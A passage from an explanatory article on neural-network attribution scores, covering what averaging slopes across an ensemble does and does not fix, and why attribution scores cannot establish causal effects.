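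The averaged slopes are then exactly the slopes of a committee that averages the networks' outputs. The same is true of integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, and of basic LRP in ReLU networks. But these averages may describe any single network badly, including the one that a bank or hospital uses.

Several problems remain after averaging:

- **Suppressors:** Every accurate network in the first example subtracts x2, so x2 keeps its score.
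- **Divided credit:** Two copies with slopes of 0.5 each rank below x3 at 0.8, although together they count for 1. A third copy would reduce each share to 0.33.
- **The sample:** All 50 Granada networks learned from the same survey. Their average cannot show whether other passengers would have produced the same ranking.

### Why neither score establishes cause

A slope describes the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, which may never happen in reality. In the suppressor example, if the noise rises by 1, x1 and x2 both rise by 1 and the prediction stays the same. The slope of −1 for x2 applies only if x2 changes without x1, for example because an instrument is faulty. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) similarly points out that following advice based on such a model to change a suppressor may alter the prediction without affecting the real outcome.

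Columns associated with the outcome can mislead in the same way. Stained fingers may predict lung disease because smoking causes both, but washing off the stains does not prevent the disease.

More data or a better attribution method would not solve this. Suppose x and y are normally distributed with SD 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The data could come from x causing y (y = 0.8·x + noise) or from y causing x (x = 0.8·y + noise). Both produce exactly the same distribution, so a network trained to predict y from x learns a slope of about 0.8 either way. Raising x by 1 would raise y by 0.8 in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. An experiment that changes x could distinguish the two cases, but no score computed from the network could.
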